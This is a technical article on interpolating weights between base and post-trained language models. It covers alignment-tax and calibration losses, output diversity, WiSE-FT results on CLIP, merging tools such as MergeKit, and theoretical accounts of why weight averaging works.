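# Interpolating weights between base and fine-tuned language models

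## Base models, post-training and what gets lost

Weight interpolation combines two versions of a language model into a new one. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model in two phases, first to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. Interpolation averages each weight's values from before and after some or all of the second phase, in a proportion the experimenter chooses. Researchers are interested in this because the second phase makes models far more useful but also removes some properties that the first phase produced. Interpolation requires access to the weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private for their leading models, so most of the evidence on interpolated language models comes from open models with 1 to 27 billion weights.

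### From text predictor to assistant

A *base model* is the product of the first phase alone. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training on an enormous body of text raises the probability of the token that did come next, and does not reward usefulness to a reader. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the example of a French prompt that asks for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3, a base model, produced three more writing assignments, none of them about a frog. That is a reasonable way to continue a page of school exercises.

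*Post-training* is everything that turns a base model into a fine-tuned one. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training on example responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such responses and used about 13,000 prompts at this step. SFT minimises −log π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability that the model gives to the example response y* after the prompt x. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that this loss is smallest when the example response has probability one. If the data contain only one response to each prompt, the loss is therefore smallest when every other response, however good, has probability zero.

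Then comes *preference training*, which pushes the model towards responses that people, or a model of people's preferences, like better. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) does this in two steps. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and trained a separate network, the reward model, to give every response a score, so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other. They then adjusted the SFT model by trial and error to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In the notation of Dierking and colleagues, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

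E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) aims at the same objective but skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Labelers preferred the output of the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to that of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to that of the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

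The objective also gives a first hint of what might go wrong. Under standard conditions it has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, perhaps because slightly more labelers preferred one of them. With β = 10, the favoured answer's probability rises to 73%, and with β = 50 it rises to 99.3%. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can still turn a small majority among the labelers into a near-certainty in the model.

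### What post-training can take away

The first losses to attract attention were in benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues reported that after RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning about everyday events, and on French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a large one would give people a reason to use the more capable unaligned model. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary text-prediction updates into the preference training, which raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's but left smaller deficits on the other tests. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well because it reduced reward substantially and never fully recovered the SQuAD and DROP scores.

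This tax on knowledge is not universal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base version of GPT-4 and 74.0% for the version after RLHF. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) found that accuracy in the open models they tested sometimes rose after post-training and sometimes fell. They argue that accuracy is too narrow a measure of the damage. The term *alignment tax* is most useful in their wider sense, the loss of any ability or other useful property through post-training.

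A base model does not follow instructions well, but it can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot learning. For example, if a prompt contains three labelled reviews and one unlabelled review, the most likely continuation is a fourth label. Post-training does not seem to harm this ability in general. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared base and instruct (released assistant) versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and found that instruction tuning generally helped on capability benchmarks but hurt when the context had to steer the model towards a particular kind of output. Instruction tuning did help with steering in seven comparisons, but two of those involved predicting a person's chatbot preferences, which is close to what instruct models are trained to do.

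Dierking and colleagues produced a loss of this kind on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 models on multiple-choice questions in which one answer expressed, for example, an individualist attitude and the other a collectivist one, always rewarding the same side. After training on a small part of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, and in most of those failures they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. The size of the effect does not carry over to commercial assistants, because their developers mix many objectives instead of training on a single one-sided signal. But the experiment shows that the same training can change a model's default and remove an ability.

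### Calibration

A model is well *calibrated* when its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right: of all the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

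ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. If a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 50 right, the gap is |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40, and since there is only one group the ECE is 0.40 as well. Add 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, and the second group has no gap, so the ECE falls to 0.20. Lower is better, but a low value does not mean that the model is good. One that gives 25% to each option of every four-way question, and is right a quarter of the time, has an ECE of zero and knows nothing.

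Base models are fairly well calibrated. The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is in the GPT-4 report, where the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, but the post-trained model's did not. This evidence is a pair of plots for one model, and OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained that model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had earlier described a quick experiment in which models looked very miscalibrated after RLHF, but a single temperature adjustment (dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities) largely fixed the problem on several tasks. Adjusting the temperature is therefore a serious alternative to more elaborate fixes, though it cannot improve accuracy because it doesn't change which answer a model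 ranks first.

Recent work has confirmed the loss of calibration in open models. Hu and colleagues found that the ECE of seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models on a harder version of MMLU rose from at most 0.07 before post-training to at least 0.33 after it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared a DPO-tuned model with three attempts to repair its calibration, including temperature scaling, and all three improved it. The damage may persist partly because few developers look for it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess never lowers a model's score.

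### Diversity and mode collapse

A prompt can have many valid responses. In *mode collapse*, a tuned model concentrates probability on only a few of them. The modes of a distribution are its peaks. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the familiar anecdote that ChatGPT seemed able to tell only a handful of jokes.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes outputs more alike even across different prompts. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and measured how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT alone. Variety across summaries of different posts also fell, but by less.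 They found no meaningful difference on a third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, or in a preliminary experiment with models trained to follow instructions. They also found that a stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same post even less varied. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, because a penalty that holds a model near its starting point should preserve variety.

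Their baseline was the SFT model, so their experiment doesn't measure whatever SFT had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, included the SFT stage by using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the weights from every stage. They used the 7-billion-weight models, drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

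| Olmo 3 line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length before it answers) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in when the Think and Instruct models lost diversity to their training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line began from the Think SFT model, whose diversity had already collapsed, and then regained some variety. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

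Some of this variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. The tuned models' stories were more alike, but a judge model preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

These losses may be acceptable in a chat assistant. But someone who uses a model to make predictions needs events it gives a 70% probability to happen about 70% of the time, and someone who uses it to simulate a varied population, such as survey respondents, needs minority answers to appear about as often as they do among real people. A model that gives the single most approved answer with near-certainty serves both uses worse than the base model it came from.

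### The path between two models

If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ₁ for the tuned weights, interpolation produces the model with weights

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) · θ₀ + λ · θ₁

where the *coefficient* λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the tuned model. At λ = 0 the result is the starting model, at λ = 1 it is the tuned model, and at λ = 0.3 every weight sits three tenths of the way from the first to the second. Papers use various letters for this share, but all values of λ in what follows have this meaning.

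Some experiments interpolate from the SFT model instead of the base model, which changes what their results mean. Hu and colleagues start from the base, so their path covers all of post-training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) averages an SFT model with the same model after preference training. It also measures the alignment tax against the SFT model, so a tax of zero means only that preference training did no further harm. Whether the starting model matters depends on which stage of training caused the loss. In the Think line of Olmo 3, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%, so a path from the SFT model would have had very little diversity to recover.

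Since sliding λ usually improves one property at the expense of another, researchers compare methods by their *Pareto fronts*. For example, if model A scores 80 for helpfulness with an ECE of 0.45, B scores 75 with 0.20, and C scores 70 with 0.30, then B *dominates* C because it is better on both measures, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates, here A and B, and one method is better than another when its front lies further out. Which models are on the front depends on the measures used. Hu and colleagues report mixtures that dominate the instruct model on accuracy and ECE, but adding a third measure, such as how rarely a model produces toxic text, could put the instruct model back on the front.

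## The procedure and its origin in image classifiers

### Averaging two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Interpolation needs two checkpoints with the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The experimenter picks λ, applies the interpolation formula to each pair of weights and saves the results as a third checkpoint. Computing the new weights requires no training or data.

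Suppose a model had only three weights, with starting values θ₀ = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and tuned values θ₁ = (2.4, −1.0, −0.3). At λ = 0.25 the first weight becomes 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 2.1, and the same sum for the others gives (2.1, −1.0, 0.3). The formula can also take the form

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Fine-tuning changed the three weights by 0.4, 0 and −0.8, and the mixture keeps a quarter of each change. The second weight did not change, so it has the same value at every point on the path.

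The interpolated model has as many weights as either parent and needs the same storage and computation. The older way to combine two models, an *output ensemble*, runs both on every input and averages their scores, which doubles the computation for each answer. Making a mixture with another value of λ takes only arithmetic, but the experimenter still has to test it.

Averaging two models' weights usually gives a different result from averaging their outputs. For example, if a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both triple the input, but their average, (2, 2), quadruples it. Real networks have many layers with non-linear steps between them, so a model with interpolated weights isn't guaranteed to perform well. In practice it often does when one checkpoint was fine-tuned from the other.

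### WiSE-FT

Averaging weights from successive steps of one training run is a decades-old idea. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. They called the method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning.

The procedure came from work on image classification, mostly with OpenAI's CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with descriptions by training on web images and their captions. CLIP can sort images into classes without any training on those classes. The user turns each class name into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the caption that best matches the image gives the class. Fine-tuning on labelled examples makes CLIP better at classifying images like the examples, but often worse at recognizing the same objects in other forms.

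Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, varying λ in steps of 0.05, and tested the mixtures on ImageNet and on five test sets with the same kinds of object but different kinds of image. ImageNet-V2 is a new attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual scenes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

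| Test set | Original CLIP (λ = 0) | Mixture (λ = 0.5) | Standard fine-tuning (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

Standard fine-tuning gained almost ten points on ImageNet and lost nearly five on average across the shifted sets. The equal mixture beat the two original models on all six tests. Choosing between those models at random for each image would score halfway between them, at 81.4 on ImageNet and about 71 on the shifted sets. The mixture scored 86.8 and 76.9.

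ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets changed unevenly along the rest of the path. At λ = 0.2, the mixture had about two thirds of the ImageNet gain from fine-tuning. At λ = 0.4, it matched the fully tuned model on ImageNet and was 8.7 points ahead of it on the shifted sets. Accuracy on the shifted sets peaked at λ = 0.35, while ImageNet accuracy peaked between 0.60 and 0.70.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether more careful fine-tuning would do as well. In a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates (the size of each training step) gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart but scores on the shifted sets as much as 8 points apart, so a developer could not have chosen between them from ImageNet scores alone. Changing the learning rate, training for less time and penalising movement away from the original weights all gave worse trade-offs than the interpolation path. The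 only methods that matched it also averaged weights.

### The default of one half

Wortsman and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. For their CLIP models, the best fixed coefficient beat 0.5 by at most 0.4 points on the average of ImageNet and the shifted sets. They chose that coefficient using the test scores, so no other fixed coefficient could have gained more than 0.4 points on this average.

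The default of λ = 0.5 did more harm to ImageNet accuracy with other models. With Google's ALIGN, which resembles CLIP but learned from different data, the equal mixture scored 86.3 on ImageNet, compared with 88.2 for standard fine-tuning. A third model, pre-trained on a large set of labelled images, lost 2.5 points on ImageNet at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.8 it lost at most 0.2 points and still gained 2.2 points on the shifted sets.

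The best λ also depends on the amount of training data. When Wortsman and colleagues tuned only CLIP's final layer on one example per class, the original model beat the tuned one, and mixtures close to the original did best. With more examples, the best mixtures were closer to the tuned model.

The size of a gain also depends on which parent model it is measured against. The largest reported improvement over standard fine-tuning is 23 points, on a test of video frames. The fine-tuned model scored 66.5 and the equal mixture 89.7, but the original CLIP scored 95.8, so the unmodified model was the best choice for that test alone.

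### When only the last layer changes

In one case, averaging weights and averaging outputs are exactly the same. CLIP's image encoder turns an image x into a list of features g(x), and a final layer, the linear classifier, multiplies those features by a matrix W to get one score per class. If fine-tuning changes only W, from W₀ to W₁, the mixture's scores are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − λ)W₀ + λW₁] = (1 − λ) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + λ · g(x)ᵀW₁

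The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' scores. The equation holds because both models use the same features and the scores depend linearly on W. If fine-tuning also changes the encoder, the features differ and the equation fails.

An average of two models can be more accurate than either one. Suppose the original model scores a drawing of a lemon 6 for "lemon" and 1 for "tennis ball", while the tuned model gives 2 and 3. The equal average is 4 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", so the original's correct answer wins because its lead is larger. Wortsman and colleagues found that the tuned model had larger leads on ImageNet and the original had larger leads on the shifted sets. When the two disagreed, the mixture matched the original's answer more often than the tuned model's on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, the one built to resemble ImageNet.

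Tuning the last layer alone gave smaller gains. At λ = 0.5, the mixture scored 83.7 on ImageNet, 1.5 points below the tuned classifier. On the shifted sets it scored 75.9, 3.3 points above the tuned classifier.

### Where the average fails

Wortsman and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only image classification, though they expected the method to carry over to language. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) later found a case within image classification where it failed. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, they compared several methods for keeping models robust when training images are scarce. One of their datasets, Camelyon, consists of microscope images of tissue that a model must label as tumour or normal. The two classes are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP on the full training set of about 300,000 images and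 on subsets of 3,000 to 30,000, then measured accuracy on images from the training hospitals and from elsewhere.

| λ | Full data, training hospitals | Full data, elsewhere | Small subsets, training hospitals | Small subsets, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| 1 (tuned) | 99.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

The equal mixture was far worse than the tuned model in every column. With the small subsets it was also about ten points worse than choosing between the two models at random, so averaging destroyed some of the tuned model's abilities.

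Singh and colleagues chose among these three coefficients by accuracy on the training hospitals, which gave λ = 1 for Camelyon, the plain fine-tuned model with no averaging. Their main finding, that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method to improve robustness significantly across all three of their datasets, therefore includes a result from an unaveraged model. They did not try values between 0.5 and 1, and a mixture at λ = 0.9 might have helped.

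This is probably because the original CLIP could not tell tumour from normal tissue, and so had nothing to contribute. A weak original model is not necessarily a problem. On iWildCam, a dataset for identifying species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the original CLIP averaged only about 17% per class on images from unfamiliar cameras, which is well above chance for 182 classes. WiSE-FT improved robustness there at every amount of training data.

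The gain may also depend on how the fine-tuning was done. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP while also training it to match the original model's features on images with some regions replaced. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones hardly improved the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted test sets. The fine-tuning method already aimed to preserve the original model's robustness, which may have left little for averaging to restore.

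### Spherical interpolation, DARE-TIES and MergeKit

Linear averaging follows a straight line between two sets of weights. *Spherical linear interpolation* (SLERP), a technique from 1985, treats them as two arrows from the same origin and follows an arc between them:

θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ₀ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · θ₁

Here Ω is the angle between the weight vectors θ₀ and θ₁, given by cos Ω = (θ₀ · θ₁) / (‖θ₀‖ ‖θ₁‖). If both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the linear midpoint has length 0.71 and the SLERP midpoint has length 1. At small angles the two methods give nearly the same result. At 10 degrees, for example, SLERP with λ = 0.5 multiplies each set of weights by 0.502 instead of 0.5. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little relative to their size, so the choice between linear interpolation and SLERP should rarely matter much for a model and its fine-tuned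 version.

*DARE-TIES* works on the changes that fine-tuning made to a shared base model. It deletes a random share of them and enlarges the rest to compensate. Where several tuned models moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction.

Many people who merge language models use MergeKit, an open-source toolkit from the company Arcee that implements all these methods. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) tested four of them on two 7-billion-weight models derived from the Llama 2 base model. They were Meta's chat version and Meditron, which was trained further on medical text.

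| Model | Medical licensing questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 35.9 | 46.4 |
| Meditron | 38.4 | 33.1 |
| Linear average | 39.1 | 48.4 |
| SLERP | 39.2 | 48.0 |
| TIES (DARE-TIES without the random deletion) | 38.7 | 45.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 36.4 | 41.2 |

In Goddard and colleagues' comparison, SLERP and linear averaging differed by less than half a point on all six benchmarks, and the largest gap, on MMLU, favoured linear averaging. These results give little support to their claim that SLERP's success shows that an arc often avoids losses that a straight line runs into. The two sparser methods did worse than either, at least with these settings. The experiment merged two descendants of one base model, so it does not show how any of the methods behaves on the path from a base model to its assistant version.

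### What a merge needs

Outsiders can interpolate between a base model and its fine-tuned assistant only if the company releases both sets of weights, so they cannot do it when the company releases the assistant but keeps the base model private.

The two models must also have the same architecture, down to the name and shape of each block of weights, and share an origin. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives one that does no better than chance. WiSE-FT further required that the model could already attempt the task before fine-tuning, as CLIP could. Base language models easily meet this condition because the base and the assistant both predict the next token.

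Hardware rarely limits merging. MergeKit loads only the blocks it needs at each moment, and according to Arcee's *mergekit* documentation, a merge can run without a graphics processor.

The vocabulary needs more care because post-training often adds special tokens, for example to mark where a user's message begins. Each token has its own row of weights, its *embedding*, so if the base model lacks a token that the assistant has, the two embedding tables no longer line up. MergeKit can build a combined vocabulary and copy the assistant's embedding into the base model before averaging, so the token keeps its tuned embedding at every value of λ. A base model may instead have a reserved slot for the token that it hardly used in training. Averaging then pulls the assistant's trained embedding towards a nearly meaningless one, which the user can prevent by telling MergeKit to use the assistant's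 embedding for both models.

The *chat template* is the fixed layout that places special tokens around each message. MergeKit can pick a template automatically or use one the user chooses, but it can't determine whether a mixture should be prompted with a template. The assistant was trained on prompts in this template, while the base model may not have been. Mixtures close to the base model may therefore score poorly because the prompt format is unfamiliar rather than because they have lost ability, so a fair comparison of mixtures has to include the prompt format used.

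## Why a mixture of two sets of weights works at all

Averaging a model's weights with those of its own fine-tuned version usually produces a model that performs well, even though the non-linear steps in a network mean it could easily perform badly. Researchers have explained this through the shape of the training loss, the features the two models use, and the effect of small weight changes on the outputs. These explanations are compatible, but none fully explains why some mixtures outperform both original models.

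### Low loss along the line

We can picture the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the weights. Training moves a model downhill until it reaches a low place. Interpolation follows a straight line between two low places, and if that line crosses a ridge, the mixtures there perform badly.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured the height of such ridges in image classifiers. The *error barrier* is the highest error anywhere on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints. If the endpoints misclassify 8% and 10% of images and the worst mixture misclassifies 30%, the barrier is 21 points. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* when the barrier is close to zero, in practice below 2 points.

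Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network, trained each on the same images in a different random order and with different random alterations, and tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two sets of trained weights. When they copied the network before any training, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. When they trained the network for a while before copying it, this rise in error, called a barrier, shrank and then disappeared. It disappeared after 3% of training for a small classifier called ResNet-20, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two networks and gave the copies a full training run after the split. The barriers were the same, so the shorter training time was not the cause.

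Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the fully pre-trained model, long past these points. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a classifier pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including sorting sketches and reading chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between the two runs, and some mixtures were slightly better than either endpoint. Networks trained from scratch on the same tasks had clear barriers between them, even when both runs began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks were also much closer together. On a task with ordinary photographs, two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. Each fine-tuned network was about 165 from the pre-trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned networks all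 sit in one flat *basin* of the landscape, and that a mixture can do better than its endpoints because it is nearer the centre.

These experiments mostly compared two models trained separately from one starting point, whereas a base model is itself the starting point for its assistant. Hu and colleagues cite Frankle and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuned models stay connected to the weights they started from, but Frankle and colleagues did not make that comparison. The closest evidence comes from Wortsman and colleagues, who found that accuracy stays high on the straight line from CLIP to its fine-tuned version. They left the exact shape of the landscape as an open problem. It is also unclear which loss should stay low between a base model and its assistant, because pre-training minimises errors in predicting text while post-training pursues other goals. The line could be flat for one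 loss and not for the other.

Language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights can still end up in different basins. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined such models, trained on tasks like judging whether two sentences mean the same or whether a sentence is grammatical. They fell into a few separate basins. Models in the same basin tended to handle unfamiliar kinds of data in the same way, so a barrier between two models may be a sign that they have learned to solve the task differently.

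The low-loss region also seems to end soon after the tuned model (λ = 1). When Hu and colleagues extrapolated past it, the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2. They propose that instruction tuning drives a model into a sharp minimum, where it is very confident, and that interpolation moves it back towards the broader basin of the base model. They report no measurements of the loss landscape to test this.

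Connectivity explains why a mixture is not broken. It does not explain why the mixture would keep useful abilities from both parents.

### Features that fail separately

Lin and colleagues studied that question with a simplified theory of classifiers, in which a model decides by adding up features, or clues to the right answer. For example, a dog's outline and the texture of its fur are both clues that a picture shows a dog. Each clue is weak because, for any given class, it points to a randomly chosen class with probability p. The theory also assumes that the clues are independent and that the data contain little other noise.

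Suppose two models use n clues each, and n_o of those clues are the same. If the models do the same task, the theory gives these accuracies:

each model alone: F_p((1 − p) · √n)

the average of the two: F_p((1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n_o))

Here F_p is a function that increases with the number in brackets, so the average is as accurate as a single model with 2n² / (n + n_o) clues. If each model uses 20 clues, the average matches a single model with 40 when the two share none, about 27 when they share 10, and 20 when they share all of them. A mixture of models that use different clues is more reliable because the clues are less likely to fail together.

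If the two models do tasks with no classes in common, the theory gives no gain at all, because one model's classifier contributes nothing to the other's task. Lin and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 compares the two cases. Writing ξ for the gain in accuracy from averaging, averaged over both tasks, it states that

ξ(same task) − ξ(unrelated tasks) = F_p((1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n_o)) − F_p((1 − p) · √n) ≥ 0

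with equality when the models share all their clues. Averaging therefore helps more when the tasks are similar, and less when the models already rely on the same clues.

The proposition's formula appears to fit an average of the two models' outputs better than an average of their weights. In Lin and colleagues' definition of a weight average, a clue that both models use is doubled twice, once when the model selects its clues and again when the classifier adds them up, so it counts four times as much as a clue that only one model uses. The effective number of clues is then (2n + 2n_o)² / (2n + 14n_o). If each model uses 20 clues, this is still 40 when they share none, but 20 when they share 10. On this reading, the gain disappears once the models share half their clues, and a model probably shares far more than half with its own fine-tuned version.

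To apply the theory to language models, Lin and colleagues treat ordinary language tasks as one task and earning a high preference reward as the other. They argue that the two tasks are most similar in a network's early layers, since both need good representations of words, and that averaging should therefore help most there. Their experiments on averaging by layer support this, but the theory doesn't clearly predict it, because early layers may also share the most features, which reduces the gain. In a chest X-ray network that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned, the features' similarity to those of the pre-trained network, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last.

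Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the framework addresses classification. It has a single layer of features, while the language model they tested has 26 layers, and it does not model token-by-token generation. It also treats the two models as if they had learned separately. It is best read as an intuition about why combining different evidence helps, not as a prediction for any particular language model.

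### Mixing weights as mixing outputs

A third explanation concerns what the mixed model outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Let z₀ and z₁ be the logits of the starting and tuned models for the same prompt, and let Δ = θ₁ − θ₀ be the change that tuning made to the weights. If the change is small enough, the logits move in proportion to it:

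z(θ₀ + λΔ) ≈ z₀ + λ · JΔ

J is the table of derivatives that records how much each logit responds to each weight. At λ = 1 the left-hand side is z₁, so JΔ ≈ z₁ − z₀. Putting this back into the formula gives

z(θ(λ)) ≈ (1 − λ) · z₀ + λ · z₁

The mixed model's logits are approximately the weighted average of its parents' logits. Since exponentiating turns sums into products, its probabilities are approximately

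p_λ ∝ p₀^(1−λ) · p₁^λ

Mixing the two models' weights can act like mixing their scores, which gives a geometric average of their probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues showed that this relation is exact for CLIP models in which only the last layer changed. For a fully fine-tuned model, it holds only to the extent that the network responds roughly linearly to the weight change.

Suppose only three tokens can come next. At λ = 0.5 the formula takes the square root of the product of each token's two probabilities: √(0.5 × 0.95) = 0.689, √(0.3 × 0.04) = 0.110 and √(0.2 × 0.01) = 0.045. Dividing each by their total, 0.843, gives the last row of the table. The entropy column measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0 when one token is certain to 1.10 when all three are equally likely.

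| Model | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Tuned (λ = 1) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The mixture still prefers token A, but it is less certain and gives the other tokens a realistic chance, which is desirable if post-training has made the model overconfident. Simply averaging the probabilities would instead give token A 0.725 and token C 0.105. Under the geometric average, a token gets a substantial probability only if neither model makes it very unlikely. If the tuned model gave token C a probability of 0.0001, the mixture would give it about 0.006, while a simple average would still give it about 0.1. A mixture could therefore keep much of the tuned model's avoidance of certain outputs, provided that the tuned model had made them extremely unlikely.

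### Mixing as a stronger penalty

The geometric average has a precise meaning for preference training. Let η be the strength of the KL penalty, the 1/β of the first section. The exact solution given there becomes

π_η(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / η)

Mixing this with the starting model gives

π₀^(1−λ) · π_η^λ ∝ π₀ · exp(λ · r / η) = π₀ · exp(r / (η/λ))

which is exactly the ideal result of training with the penalty η/λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved this. At λ = 0.5 the mixture behaves as if the developer had doubled the penalty. In the earlier example with β = 50, where a reward difference of 0.1 gave the favoured answer a probability of 99.3%, the equal mixture lowers it to 92.4%.

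The result depends on starting from the penalty's reference model, which is usually the SFT model. A path that starts at the base model, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, also undoes part of the supervised fine-tuning, and the proof doesn't cover that. The proof also assumes that training reached the ideal solution.

The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose both models begin a response with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "No" they always continue identically. After "Yes" there are two possible continuations, to which the starting model gives 90% and 10% and the tuned model 10% and 90%. Mixing token by token at λ = 0.5 leaves "Yes" at 50%. Mixing whole responses lowers it to 37.5%, because the geometric average gives less probability to responses on which the models disagree. Token-by-token mixing can't account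 for this when choosing the first word, because the models only disagree later.

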